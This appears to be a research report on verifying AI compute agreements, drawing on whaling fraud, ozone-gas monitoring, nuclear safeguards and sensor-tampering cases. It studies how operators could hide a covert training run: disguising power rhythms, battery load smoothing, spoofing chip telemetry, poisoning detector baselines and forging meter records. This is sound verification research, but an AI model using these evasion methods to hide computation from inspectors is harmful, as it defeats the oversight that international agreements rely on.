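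The false reports led the IWC to make a bad rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting many of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

### The people who kept the records

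In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a senior Russian scientist admitted the deception in a speech to 1,500 marine mammal scientists. The preface to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the biologist Alfred Berzin, describes the speech as in effect a national confession. Soviet biologists then began giving the IWC their original data. One of them, Dimitri Tormosov, had smuggled nearly 60,000 pages out of a ministry laboratory, one at a time, and hidden them in his potato cellar. Another, Yuri Mikhalev, had sent copies to colleagues elsewhere and had lost his research post for complaining about the fake figures.

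Insiders and preserved secret records, not measurement, exposed the Soviet catches. A government that cheated on an AI agreement would probably keep accurate records too, because engineers cannot debug or repeat a training run from false ones. Some of its staff would have read the accurate records. But the Soviet biologists stayed publicly silent until the government they feared had gone, long after the whaling ended, and an inspectorate that relied on whistleblowers might wait just as long.

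### A test of Japan's reported lengths

A statistical test revealed false reports by Japan without the help of a Japanese insider. Until 1972 whalers could not legally take a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the lengths Japan had reported for female sperm whales from the Southern Hemisphere with the true lengths that Tormosov had preserved from one Soviet fleet.

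| Length of female | Soviet fleet, true records, 1960–71 | Japan, reported, 1960–71 | Japan, reported, 1972–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11.1 m | 5,090 (91.9%) | 97 (1.7%) | 1,125 (67.6%) |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 293 (5.3%) | 16 (0.3%) | 388 (23.3%) |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 129 (2.3%) | 5,133 (88.5%) | 131 (7.9%) |
| Over 12.0 m | 24 (0.4%) | 553 (9.5%) | 21 (1.3%) |

Only 2.8% of the Soviet females reached the legal length, compared with 98.1% of the Japanese ones. (The paper's abstract gives 98.5%, but 5,686 out of 5,799 is 98.1%.) The jump at the legal limit is even stronger evidence of false reporting, because Japan reported 16 females in the half-metre just below it and 5,133 in the half-metre just above.

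Careful selection by the gunners is unlikely to explain the Japanese figures. The gunners had to judge a whale's length by eye from a moving boat, so they should have made far more than 113 mistakes in twelve years. If they met the same mix of whales as the Soviet fleet, they would have had to look over about 200,000 females to find 5,686 of legal size. The true number would probably be higher, because Soviet crews sought out the largest whales to meet their targets. Both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50° S, so a difference in hunting grounds doesn't explain the figures either.

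*What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found this pattern in the North Pacific. Of the females that Japan reported for 1968 and 1969, 97.3% were of legal size, compared with 6.6% of those in the Soviet records.

The test shows that Japan falsified lengths in bulk, but not whether it also misreported how many whales it killed or their sex. The test also needed trustworthy data on the same whales, which nobody outside the Soviet Union had before the 1990s. Better evidence might not have helped at the time. In 1965 the IWC said it already had "massive evidence" that whalers were ignoring the size limit, but it did nothing.

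An AI inspectorate could similarly compare a data centre's register with registers from sites it trusts. However, developers can choose the size of a training run in a way that whalers cannot choose the length of a whale. If states had to declare every run above 10^26 operations, a cluster of runs just below that level might only mean that developers had planned their work to avoid having to declare it. And a state that knew the distribution of the trusted data could invent figures to match it, which Japan's whalers evidently did not try to do.

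### What the observers of 1972 changed

Once observers were on board, the share of females in Japan's reported catch that were above the old minimum length fell from 98.1% to 9.1%. Clapham and Ivashchenko rightly treat this as further evidence of earlier cheating. It is weaker evidence that the observers made the difference, because a new minimum length of 9.2 metres came into force in the same year, and whalers no longer had any reason to report a 10-metre whale as a 12-metre one. We can't tell from these figures whether the observers or the lower limit mattered more.

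The Soviet Union ended its largest illegal catches after 1972 but continued to cheat. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. Each fleet had one observer for a factory ship and 15 to 25 catching boats. When a boat had killed a protected whale, its crew radioed the factory ship so that the crew there could distract the observer for the half hour or so it took to cut up the whale. Observers will miss violations if they have to be in the right place at the right moment and their hosts know where that is. This is one argument for unattended sensors, although hosts also know where those are.

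### How air samples reveal emissions

The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Its Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which mainly warm the climate. Countries report their production and use of these gases to a UN office, the Ozone Secretariat. Two scientific networks provide independent evidence by measuring the gases in the air at remote sites. One is the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the other.

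The global calculation resembles the material balances of the nuclear inspectors. Let B be the amount of a gas in the atmosphere, ΔB its increase over a year, and τ the gas's average lifetime before natural processes break it down. Emissions E must cover both the increase and the loss:

E = ΔB + B/τ

For example, emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, can be estimated from its concentration in the air. In 2023 the air contained 36.8 parts per trillion of HFC-23, 0.97 more than the year before. One part per trillion across the whole atmosphere weighs about 12.4 thousand tonnes (kt), so the increase was about 12.0 kt. The policy institute IISD gives the gas's lifetime as 222 years, which puts the annual loss at about 2.1 kt. Adding the loss to the increase gives emissions of about 14.1 kt. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) obtained 14.2 ± 0.7 kt in *Report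 of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, using a fuller model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes.

To find out where a gas came from, scientists need a station close enough to detect bursts of polluted air. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual approach. A weather model follows about 20,000 simulated particles for each hour of measurements and records where they passed within 40 metres of the ground. This gives a "footprint", a map of how strongly emissions from each place would affect the reading at the station. The scientists start with a rough guess at the region's emissions and adjust it until the predicted readings match the real ones.

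Emissions estimates depend partly on the weather model and the starting guess, so Western and colleagues estimated east Asian emissions in four ways, choosing both independently for each.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

Countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11 for uses that release it, such as making insulating foam, by 2010. But air measurements from 2012 to 2017 implied that emissions had risen. Legal leaks from old foam and refrigerators would account for some emissions but not for a rise. Researchers traced about 60% of the rise to eastern China. They also found elevated emissions there of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which can escape during CFC-11 production. This pointed to new production, not just leaks from old products.

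Emissions then fell substantially. NOAA's summary of the 2022 ozone assessment says the measurements had revealed which region at least half of the unexpected emissions came from. It adds that it was impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because of gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about leaks from old products.

Measurement can also clear a country of suspicion. China had to phase out CFC-12 as well. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, from 6,814 new air measurements, that it succeeded.

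### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 has proved more difficult. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy the HFC-23 from their HCFC-22 plants "to the extent practicable", and countries report destroying nearly all of it. Yet Montzka and colleagues found that 11.4 to 12.8 kt of HFC-23 emissions in 2023, most of the total, were missing from the reports.

A station on the South Korean island of Jeju provides the clearest regional evidence. Its measurements imply that eastern China emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 kt in 2023, but China reported 0.9 kt for the whole country. China also reported generating about 19.3 kt, so it was in effect claiming to have kept 95% of the gas out of the air. If the measured gas came from the declared plants, the true share was at most about 71%. After earlier findings from the same station, an official at China's environment ministry said the ministry was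 looking into the issue, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*.

There was also a discrepancy in north-western Europe, where measured emissions from seven countries came to 0.15 kt while their latest reports added up to 0.02 kt. These amounts are much smaller than China's, but the ratio of measured to reported emissions is larger.

The regional estimates total 6.1 ± 0.7 kt, or about 43% of global emissions. Scientists cannot say where the rest came from. The Jeju station does not detect all of China's emissions, and there are no regional estimates since 2019 for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina.

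### What could explain the gap

The timing suggests that some countries have overstated how much HFC-23 they destroy. From 1995 to 2014, reports and air measurements agreed well, differing by an average of 0.7 ± 1.0 kt a year. For part of that time, a UN climate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, supported and independently verified the destruction of HFC-23, mostly in China. A gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15 kt within five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported increasing destruction by more than 15 kt.

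The UN scheme had the plants' reports checked, but it also gave the plants sellable credits for the gas they destroyed. The good agreement may therefore owe as much to the payments as to the checks.

Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, say their findings suggest that countries have destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported. Montzka and colleagues use the same measurements but regard the cause as unresolved, because an unknown source, or a known one that countries underestimate, would produce the same gap between reported and measured emissions. They also think that much of the reported destruction was real. Emissions in 2023 were about 1.1% of HCFC-22 production, roughly half what they would have been if plants had released all their HFC-23.

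The other known sources of HFC-23 seem too small to explain the gap. Other gases turn into HFC-23 in the atmosphere, but this produced less than 0.22 kt in 2023. The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated emissions from all known sources at 1.6 to 3.7 kt a year, which leaves at least 9.6 kt unexplained.

With other gases, a gap may involve no violation. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, studied three CFCs whose emissions had not fallen as expected. They attribute most of the recent emissions to HFC factories that use CFCs as ingredients or create them by accident. Countries have to report CFCs that they produce as ingredients, but not accidental by-products or CFCs that a plant makes and uses up within one continuous process. Some of the unexpected gas may therefore come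 from production that nobody had to declare.

The 2026 talks did not resolve the question. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) updated the HFC-23 figures, and the treaty's members discussed the gap in Kigali in November. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They also considered new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, so they made no decision.

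### Whether computing leaves anything similar

The air measurements work because these gases last for years or centuries and spread around the world. A country can't contain its emissions or remove them afterwards, and scientists can detect them from another country. The Jeju station measured emissions from China with only South Korea's permission.

No known product of computation can be traced as CFC-11 can. Outside observers can detect a data centre's electricity use and heat, but these do not accumulate, and they are much weaker evidence of what caused them than a molecule of CFC-11 is. A trained model does last, but its owner can store it on a few disks.

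The nearest equivalent to the global total of a gas may be the number of advanced chips that factories have made. Chips last for years, and an inspectorate could compare the number produced with the number that states declare. As with Iraq's growth medium, a shortfall in the declared number would show that chips were missing, but not where they were or whether anyone was using them.

Even a good equivalent for AI might be too slow. Adam and colleagues published their estimate of 2023 emissions in December 2024. That delay is acceptable for a gas that does its damage over centuries, but the hidden training run at the hypothetical 100 MW site would take only 230 days.

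## Can physical consistency checks expose fabricated data-centre and utility records?

A data centre's electricity use, heat, chips and computation depend on one another, so an operator who falsifies one of these figures usually has to falsify others to match. Three relations connect them:

- facility power = power used by the chips and their servers × overhead ratio
- heat removed ≈ electricity used
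- computation = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The overhead ratio accounts for cooling and losses in the power supply. *Utilisation* is the chips' actual rate as a fraction of their peak rate. The second relation holds because a data centre stores very little energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat.

The invented 100 MW site has 50,000 chips, each accounting for 2 kW of the site's power. This could be 1.6 kW for the chip and its share of the servers and network, multiplied by an overhead ratio of 1.25. If each chip has a peak rate of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and sustains 40% of it, or 10^15, the site performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 30 days.

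The result depends heavily on the type of chip. Suppose the site used an older type that drew 1.4 kW before overhead and had a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. The same 100 MW would then run about 57,000 chips, but at 40% utilisation they would perform only about 6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. An operator could therefore declare the older type and understate the site's computation by half without altering the electricity records. Inspectors would have to examine the chips on site to detect this.

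If the power meter were accurate to 5%, the error would leave room for about 6.5 × 10^24 hidden operations in 30 days, or about 5 × 10^25 over the 230 days of the hypothetical hidden run. That is half of what the run needs, so the meter should reveal the run if the operator simply left its 10 MW out of the records.

### Forged utility records

The operator could alter its own meter readings, but the electricity supplier also has a record. Unlike Iraq's suppliers, which were abroad, a data centre's electricity supplier is usually in the same country. A state that owns the supplier, or can give it orders, can change both records.

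This is harder to falsify because the electricity that power stations produce has to equal what customers use plus what the lines lose. If the state takes 10 MW off the site's bill, it has to add 10 MW to other bills, report higher losses or report less generation. In a national grid carrying 100 GW, 10 MW is only 0.01% of the total and would be too small to notice among the losses, but it is 10% of the load at a substation that supplies only the data centre. National electricity statistics would therefore be almost useless for detecting the change, and the inspectorate would want its own meter on the line into the site.

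A verifier could also ask the operator and the supplier for separate daily commitments to their readings, so that neither could later revise its figures to fit the other's. A state could still arrange matching false figures in advance, but it would have to do so every day.

A site with its own power station can avoid the grid. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the power readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat. For example, if a hidden generator supplied 10 MW to extra chips, the grid meter would not record it, but the cooling system would have to remove another 10 MW of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10°C, removing that heat takes an extra 240 kg of water per second. Inspectors with their own flow meter and thermometers would find either that extra flow or water returning warmer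 than it should.

Some of this heat is visible from outside. Thermal images can show which buildings and cooling units are warm, and cooling towers sometimes produce plumes of condensed water. These signs would probably expose a large site that the state had declared idle or left off its list. They are much less likely to reveal whether a site is using 90 or 100 MW, because roof temperatures and plumes also depend on the weather and the type of cooling. No published trials seem to have tested thermal images, plumes or grid records against a data-centre operator who was trying to deceive, so their error rates are unknown.

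### Dating a record by the mains frequency

The electricity grid also provides a way to check when a recording was made. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 cycles per second in most of Asia and Europe and 60 in the United States, but the frequency fluctuates constantly as supply and demand change. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) explains that these fluctuations are similar throughout a grid and enter recordings through the hum of electrical equipment in audio and the flicker of lamps in video. Investigators have used them to verify the time of a recording and to find where it was made.

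To apply this to a data centre, inspectors would keep their own log of the grid's frequency, which the host state could not alter later even if it controlled the grid. They could record it at any socket on the same grid, including one in an embassy. They would then extract the frequency from the host's recording, second by second, and find where it best matched the log. If f is the frequency in the recording and g the frequency in the log, the best match is at the shift k that minimises the sum of (f(t) − g(t + k))². If a recording presented as today's matched last month's log, inspectors would have reason to suspect that it was old.

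The method has several limits. The instrument has to take more than 100 readings a second to capture a 50 Hz wave, so a meter that reports average power once a second can't be used. A site with its own generators has its own frequency, which would not match the inspectors' log. And a forger can measure the grid frequency in real time and add it to invented data. A match therefore does not show that a recording is genuine, though a mismatch is good evidence that it is old (the section after next deals with replay).

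### When the operator owns most of the instruments

An inspectorate cannot put a trusted instrument everywhere. Many of the IAEA's monitoring systems are extremely expensive because the agency has to authenticate their data, and Sternat and Phillips (2021) report that this limits how many it can use. They were testing whether machine learning could draw conclusions from an array of cheap sensors instead, in a trial at a US nuclear fuel factory.

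Operators already have many instruments, so it may be possible to use a few trusted readings to check many untrusted ones. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, examined this for nuclear plants in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* (Grimes, Otto and Wilson, 2022). They first developed an algorithm that recognises operations of interest in a facility's data. They then assumed that some of the operator's instruments were authenticated and used machine learning to assess how hard it would be to conceal those operations by falsifying the other readings.

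Each additional trusted instrument rules out some false accounts that would otherwise fit the readings. Suppose the inspectorate has authenticated only the meter for the whole 100 MW site. The operator can then report 5 MW too little for one hall and 5 MW too much for another, and the total will still be right. If the inspectorate also has a trusted flow meter and thermometers on each hall's cooling water, the operator can no longer do this.

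Combining different kinds of data can also describe a facility more accurately. *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* reports that combined data from a Los Alamos site where IAEA inspectors train described the site's operations better than any single stream.

But software is not necessarily good at spotting false readings. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers inserted falsified data into records from 214 sensors and control settings at a nuclear test facility, then tried several detection methods. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate a falsified stretch of data as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.592 for the hardest type of attack to 0.739 for the easiest.

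Forgers can use the same physics as the inspectors. *Development of Defenses against False Data*, a 2018 report from Sandia, points out that someone with openly available knowledge of how a plant works can calculate roughly what its instruments should show. The operator of a data centre would also have years of real readings to work from. Consistency checks are therefore most useful against a forger who is careless, as Japan's whalers were with the lengths they reported, or who cannot change all the readings. Against a complete and carefully calculated set of false figures, inspectors can rely only on the trusted instruments.

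### How much computation a true power reading can hide

If the operator of the 100 MW site only mislabels training as serving, the power, heat and number of chips could all be as declared, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the mislabelling.

Compute accounting might still expose the false entries, if inspectors can work out how many chip-hours the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the operator ran this work efficiently:

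chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is hard to choose because it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. If inspectors assume a low figure, the operator can run the declared work more efficiently and use the time saved for undeclared work. If they assume a high figure, honest operators look guilty. For example, an operator that achieved 30% when inspectors assumed 40% could explain only three quarters of its chip-hours, far short of the 94% needed to rule out the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators become more efficient, although this would mean giving them technology.

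Another approach is to convert electricity directly into computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power reading would fail to rule out, even with a perfect meter. The answer is a lot, because the energy cost of an operation varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip it varied by a factor of about 13.5 with the format of the numbers and by a further 1.9 with their values. Inspectors have to allow for an honest operator whose work happens to be expensive. A cheat whose declared work is cheap can spend the difference:

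hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) / energy per hidden operation

An A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Suppose its declared work takes up 42% of this, or 131 trillion per second. Each declared operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the inspectors cannot tell whether 143 watts of the chip's power went to declared or hidden work. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle adds 41 watts. The hidden operations that need the least energy use 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts would power about 360 trillion of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The chip has time to do this because it can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

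This is a worst case, in which everything favours the cheat. The operations that used the least energy were also multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as a large training run probably would, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. But when the researchers ran honest and cheating workloads that used the same total energy, the cheating ones included hidden work equal to 19% to 41% of the chip's capacity.

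Inspectors could reduce the limit if they knew more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspectors know besides the power reading | Hidden work they cannot rule out, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on their own chips | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured part of a real language model | 0.071 |
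| That the chip was busy throughout, so its idle power was never at its lowest | 0.059 |

Running the work again helps only if the inspectors also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because clock speed affects how much energy the work uses. Inspectors currently have no reliable way to observe clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, and no instrument can confirm it.

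Even the last figure is too high for the 100 MW site. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s and say that extending the calculation to a whole facility is an open problem. But if 0.059 applied to every chip at the site, hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in about 157 days. The 5% metering error is a minor problem by comparison.

### Telling training from serving

The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. In training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data, work out how the model should change and update it. Serving a finished model involves no updates, and power use follows users' requests.

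The chip's own telemetry is the easiest data to collect for recognising these patterns. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia chip over about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. When they tested it on disguises it had not been trained on, it caught over 90% in 15 of 20 families of disguise, but only 43% in the hardest case.

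The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If all 50,000 chips at the 100 MW site were serving users and the inspectorate checked each once, it would wrongly flag about 1,500. An operator who controls the chips' software can invent the telemetry, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. They compared the reported power with readings from an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, which is a small example of the kind of independent check an inspectorate would need.

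An external probe avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises, and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. This caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the model updates raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

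The designers of these classifiers have to anticipate what cheating looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the declared work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so the inspectorate would have to combine the results from many chips before acting.

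The recordings of declared work also have to be accurate. If they leave out a legitimate activity, the system may raise alarms constantly, and the inspectors will know something is wrong. But if the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the system can learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work could make the system miss one form of hidden training completely, without causing any extra false alarms. It still recognised ordinary training, so a quick test would not have revealed the fault.

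### Meters for a whole facility, and load smoothing

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. A meter on the facility's main supply would be much simpler, and it might detect the regular rise and fall in power that large training runs cause. In these runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. They used simulated data because real measurements from large facilities are proprietary. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

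Making the training steps extremely uneven was the only one of eight ways to disguise the rhythm that worked well. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it would have missed nearly all the others however long the monitoring lasted. Small models trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. If that applied to large models, the 230-day hidden run would take about 440 days.

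However, these results may not apply to the hidden run, which uses only a tenth of the site. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training that accounted for 20% to 90% of the facility's AI power. The hidden run's rhythm would be fainter, and nobody has tested whether the program would find it.

Load smoothing could remove the rhythm from the main meter's readings without slowing the training. A battery between the chips and the meter can supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while they pause. This makes the load at the meter steadier, and a large enough battery could erase the rhythm completely. In the simulations, halving the rhythm lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more of it lowered the rate to between 45% and 63% at the frequencies where this hurt detection most.

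A battery would not necessarily be a sign of cheating, because an honest operator might install one to protect the grid from rapid swings in power. Inspectors could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. They could also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the server racks, the meters would have to go there too. Smoothing does not reduce the training's total energy use, so it does not hide the training from energy accounting.

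A regular rhythm in power use does not prove that a site is training a model. Other repetitive work can produce one, including some kinds of serving, and so can the chips' own power controls. An agreement might also permit small training runs, which have the same rhythm as large ones. Inspectors would have to estimate a run's size from its energy use, without knowing exactly how much energy each operation uses. They could not identify the model from either the rhythm or the energy use, so they would need the site's workload records.

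## What is known of interference with sensors left in an inspected party's hands?

Any probe or meter in a data centre would have to work in a building that the host controls. Governments and companies have interfered with monitoring instruments in similar positions. Some removed them openly, and others may have switched them off and blamed a fault. Some left the instrument alone but changed what it was measuring, or falsified the readings. Most of the arms-control cases are still disputed, but the air-pollution cases are better established because courts have convicted people.

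### Open removal in North Korea and Iran

North Korea announced its interference in advance. Since 1994 the IAEA had used seals, cameras and resident inspectors to confirm that the Yongbyon reactor and plutonium plant stayed shut under North Korea's deal with the United States. On 12 December 2002 North Korea said it would restart its facilities and asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. The IAEA replied that they had to stay and proposed a meeting of experts.

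The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor by 21 December. On 22 December it disabled all the cameras at the pond that held over 8,000 used fuel rods, and by 24 December it had cut seals at the fuel factory and the plutonium plant. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. The IAEA later reported that the inspectors took the cut metal seals home. The equipment had made the interference obvious, but the agency could no longer verify that North Korea was not diverting plutonium to weapons.

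Iran's removal of four IAEA cameras from a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts was more ambiguous. Iran took the cameras down after an apparent attack, which it blamed on Israel, damaged the site in June 2021. When inspectors saw them in September, one had been destroyed, and its recording unit and storage device were missing (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Iran said that the attack had destroyed the memory (Press TV, 2021). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said "We have doubts about that" (Khera, 2021). In June 2022, during a dispute with the IAEA's Board over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 more cameras from other sites.

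### Sensors that stopped sending

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a Russian missile test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five people and released radioactive material. Russia hosts seven stations that sample the air for such material as part of the worldwide network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that Russia's defence ministry, which conducted the missile test, also operates these stations.

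The two stations nearest the explosion, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data two days after it. According to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019), a simulation suggested that they stopped just before the radioactive plume would have arrived. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven stations were sending data by 13 August. Russia told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", and a deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. Two stations were back online by 20 August and began sending the missing data.

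If Russia meant to hide the accident, it failed, because its own weather service published a list of isotopes that confirmed a nuclear reaction had been involved. Pollack suggests in *Guest Post* (2019) that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to stop other countries from working out the engine's design. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, said that the global sensor network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data (Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*, 2019). An AI inspectorate would not have that advantage, because computation leaves no comparable trace abroad.

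Critics accuse Delhi's government of switching off air-quality stations when pollution is worst. During the Diwali fireworks of October 2025, only 12 of the city's 39 stations were working at 3 a.m. Most of the others came back at about 8 a.m., after much of the smoke had cleared. The stations lost 163 hours of data over the festival, compared with 34 the year before, according to *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (Dasgupta, 2025). Officials call the accusations politically motivated.

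Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested for this kind of behaviour in the United States by checking whether air pollution monitors shut down more often on days when the local government had itself issued a pollution alert. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Random faults can't easily explain the pattern, but hot weather might, by both worsening the air and making equipment fail.

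### Changing what the sensor sees

In November 1997 Iraq was refusing to admit American members of the UN inspection teams. UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, also had cameras at Iraqi sites to monitor equipment that could make either civilian goods or weapons. Some cameras' pictures went dark, and others showed sandbags where monitored items had been the day before. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997) quotes Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, as saying that "when they turned the lights back on, there was nothing there". Iraq also stopped inspectors from changing the cassette in an air sampler, so the sampler could no longer show whether the site was making chemical weapons.

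In an annex to Hasan (1997), *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, Iraq's foreign minister denied any tampering. The minister wrote that Iraq had moved equipment to protect it from an American attack and would later return it for inspection. The minister also wrote that an exploding rocket engine had damaged one camera. UNSCOM noticed the changes within days, but the cameras could not show what Iraq was doing with the equipment elsewhere. Some of the sites could have switched to chemical weapons work within days.

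The clearest case comes from the Chinese city of Xi'an. In 2016 several people repeatedly entered an automatic air-quality station and stuffed its samplers with cotton yarn, which lowered the readings. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, summarises the court's findings. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The next afternoon the station's reading rose by 127% in an hour, while the others barely changed. China's national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit. Two of the people involved deleted surveillance footage. The court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

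In Linfen, another Chinese city, people working for the head of the environmental protection bureau interfered with six stations more than 100 times in a year. The national centre noticed abnormal data in March 2018, and a court later sentenced 16 people (Zou Shuo, 2018, *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*). The interference had gone on for almost a year, even though the authorities had previously detained someone in the city for interfering with monitoring (China Daily, *City told to correct problems of false air data*). Falsifying all six stations may have helped hide the interference, because their readings would then have agreed with one another, whereas in Xi'an the readings from neighbouring stations exposed it.

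Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without tampering with the measuring instruments, which were accurate. Software in its diesel cars detected the conditions of an official test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015 and later pleaded guilty in the United States.

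A predictable monitoring schedule allows something similar. Under US rules, some air monitors run only one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to show that the air in those areas is significantly worse on the other days. A data centre's operator could likewise comply only on days when it expected inspectors to take measurements.

### Falsified readings

At a power plant in Shandong, China, officials noticed that the waste gas was 87°C at night but 58°C by day. This suggested that the plant was switching off its sulphur-removal equipment at night, so in March 2015 they took their own measurement. They found 1,915 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, while the plant's automatic monitor falsely showed 100 (Shanghai Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *MEP investigates into environmental monitoring data fraud*, 2015).

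In a more recent case, a monitoring company in Chongqing issued 167 false reports for its clients between 2021 and 2023, according to the Chinese news report *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (凤凰网, 2026). Its staff visited the sites and took samples, but they swapped some of them and changed the clocks on some instruments. Inspectors discovered the altered times during a check at a client's factory. Prosecutors then compared the sampling records with motorway checkpoint records, the clients' gate logs and phone data. Inspectors at a data centre could use gate logs in the same way if the host did not control them.

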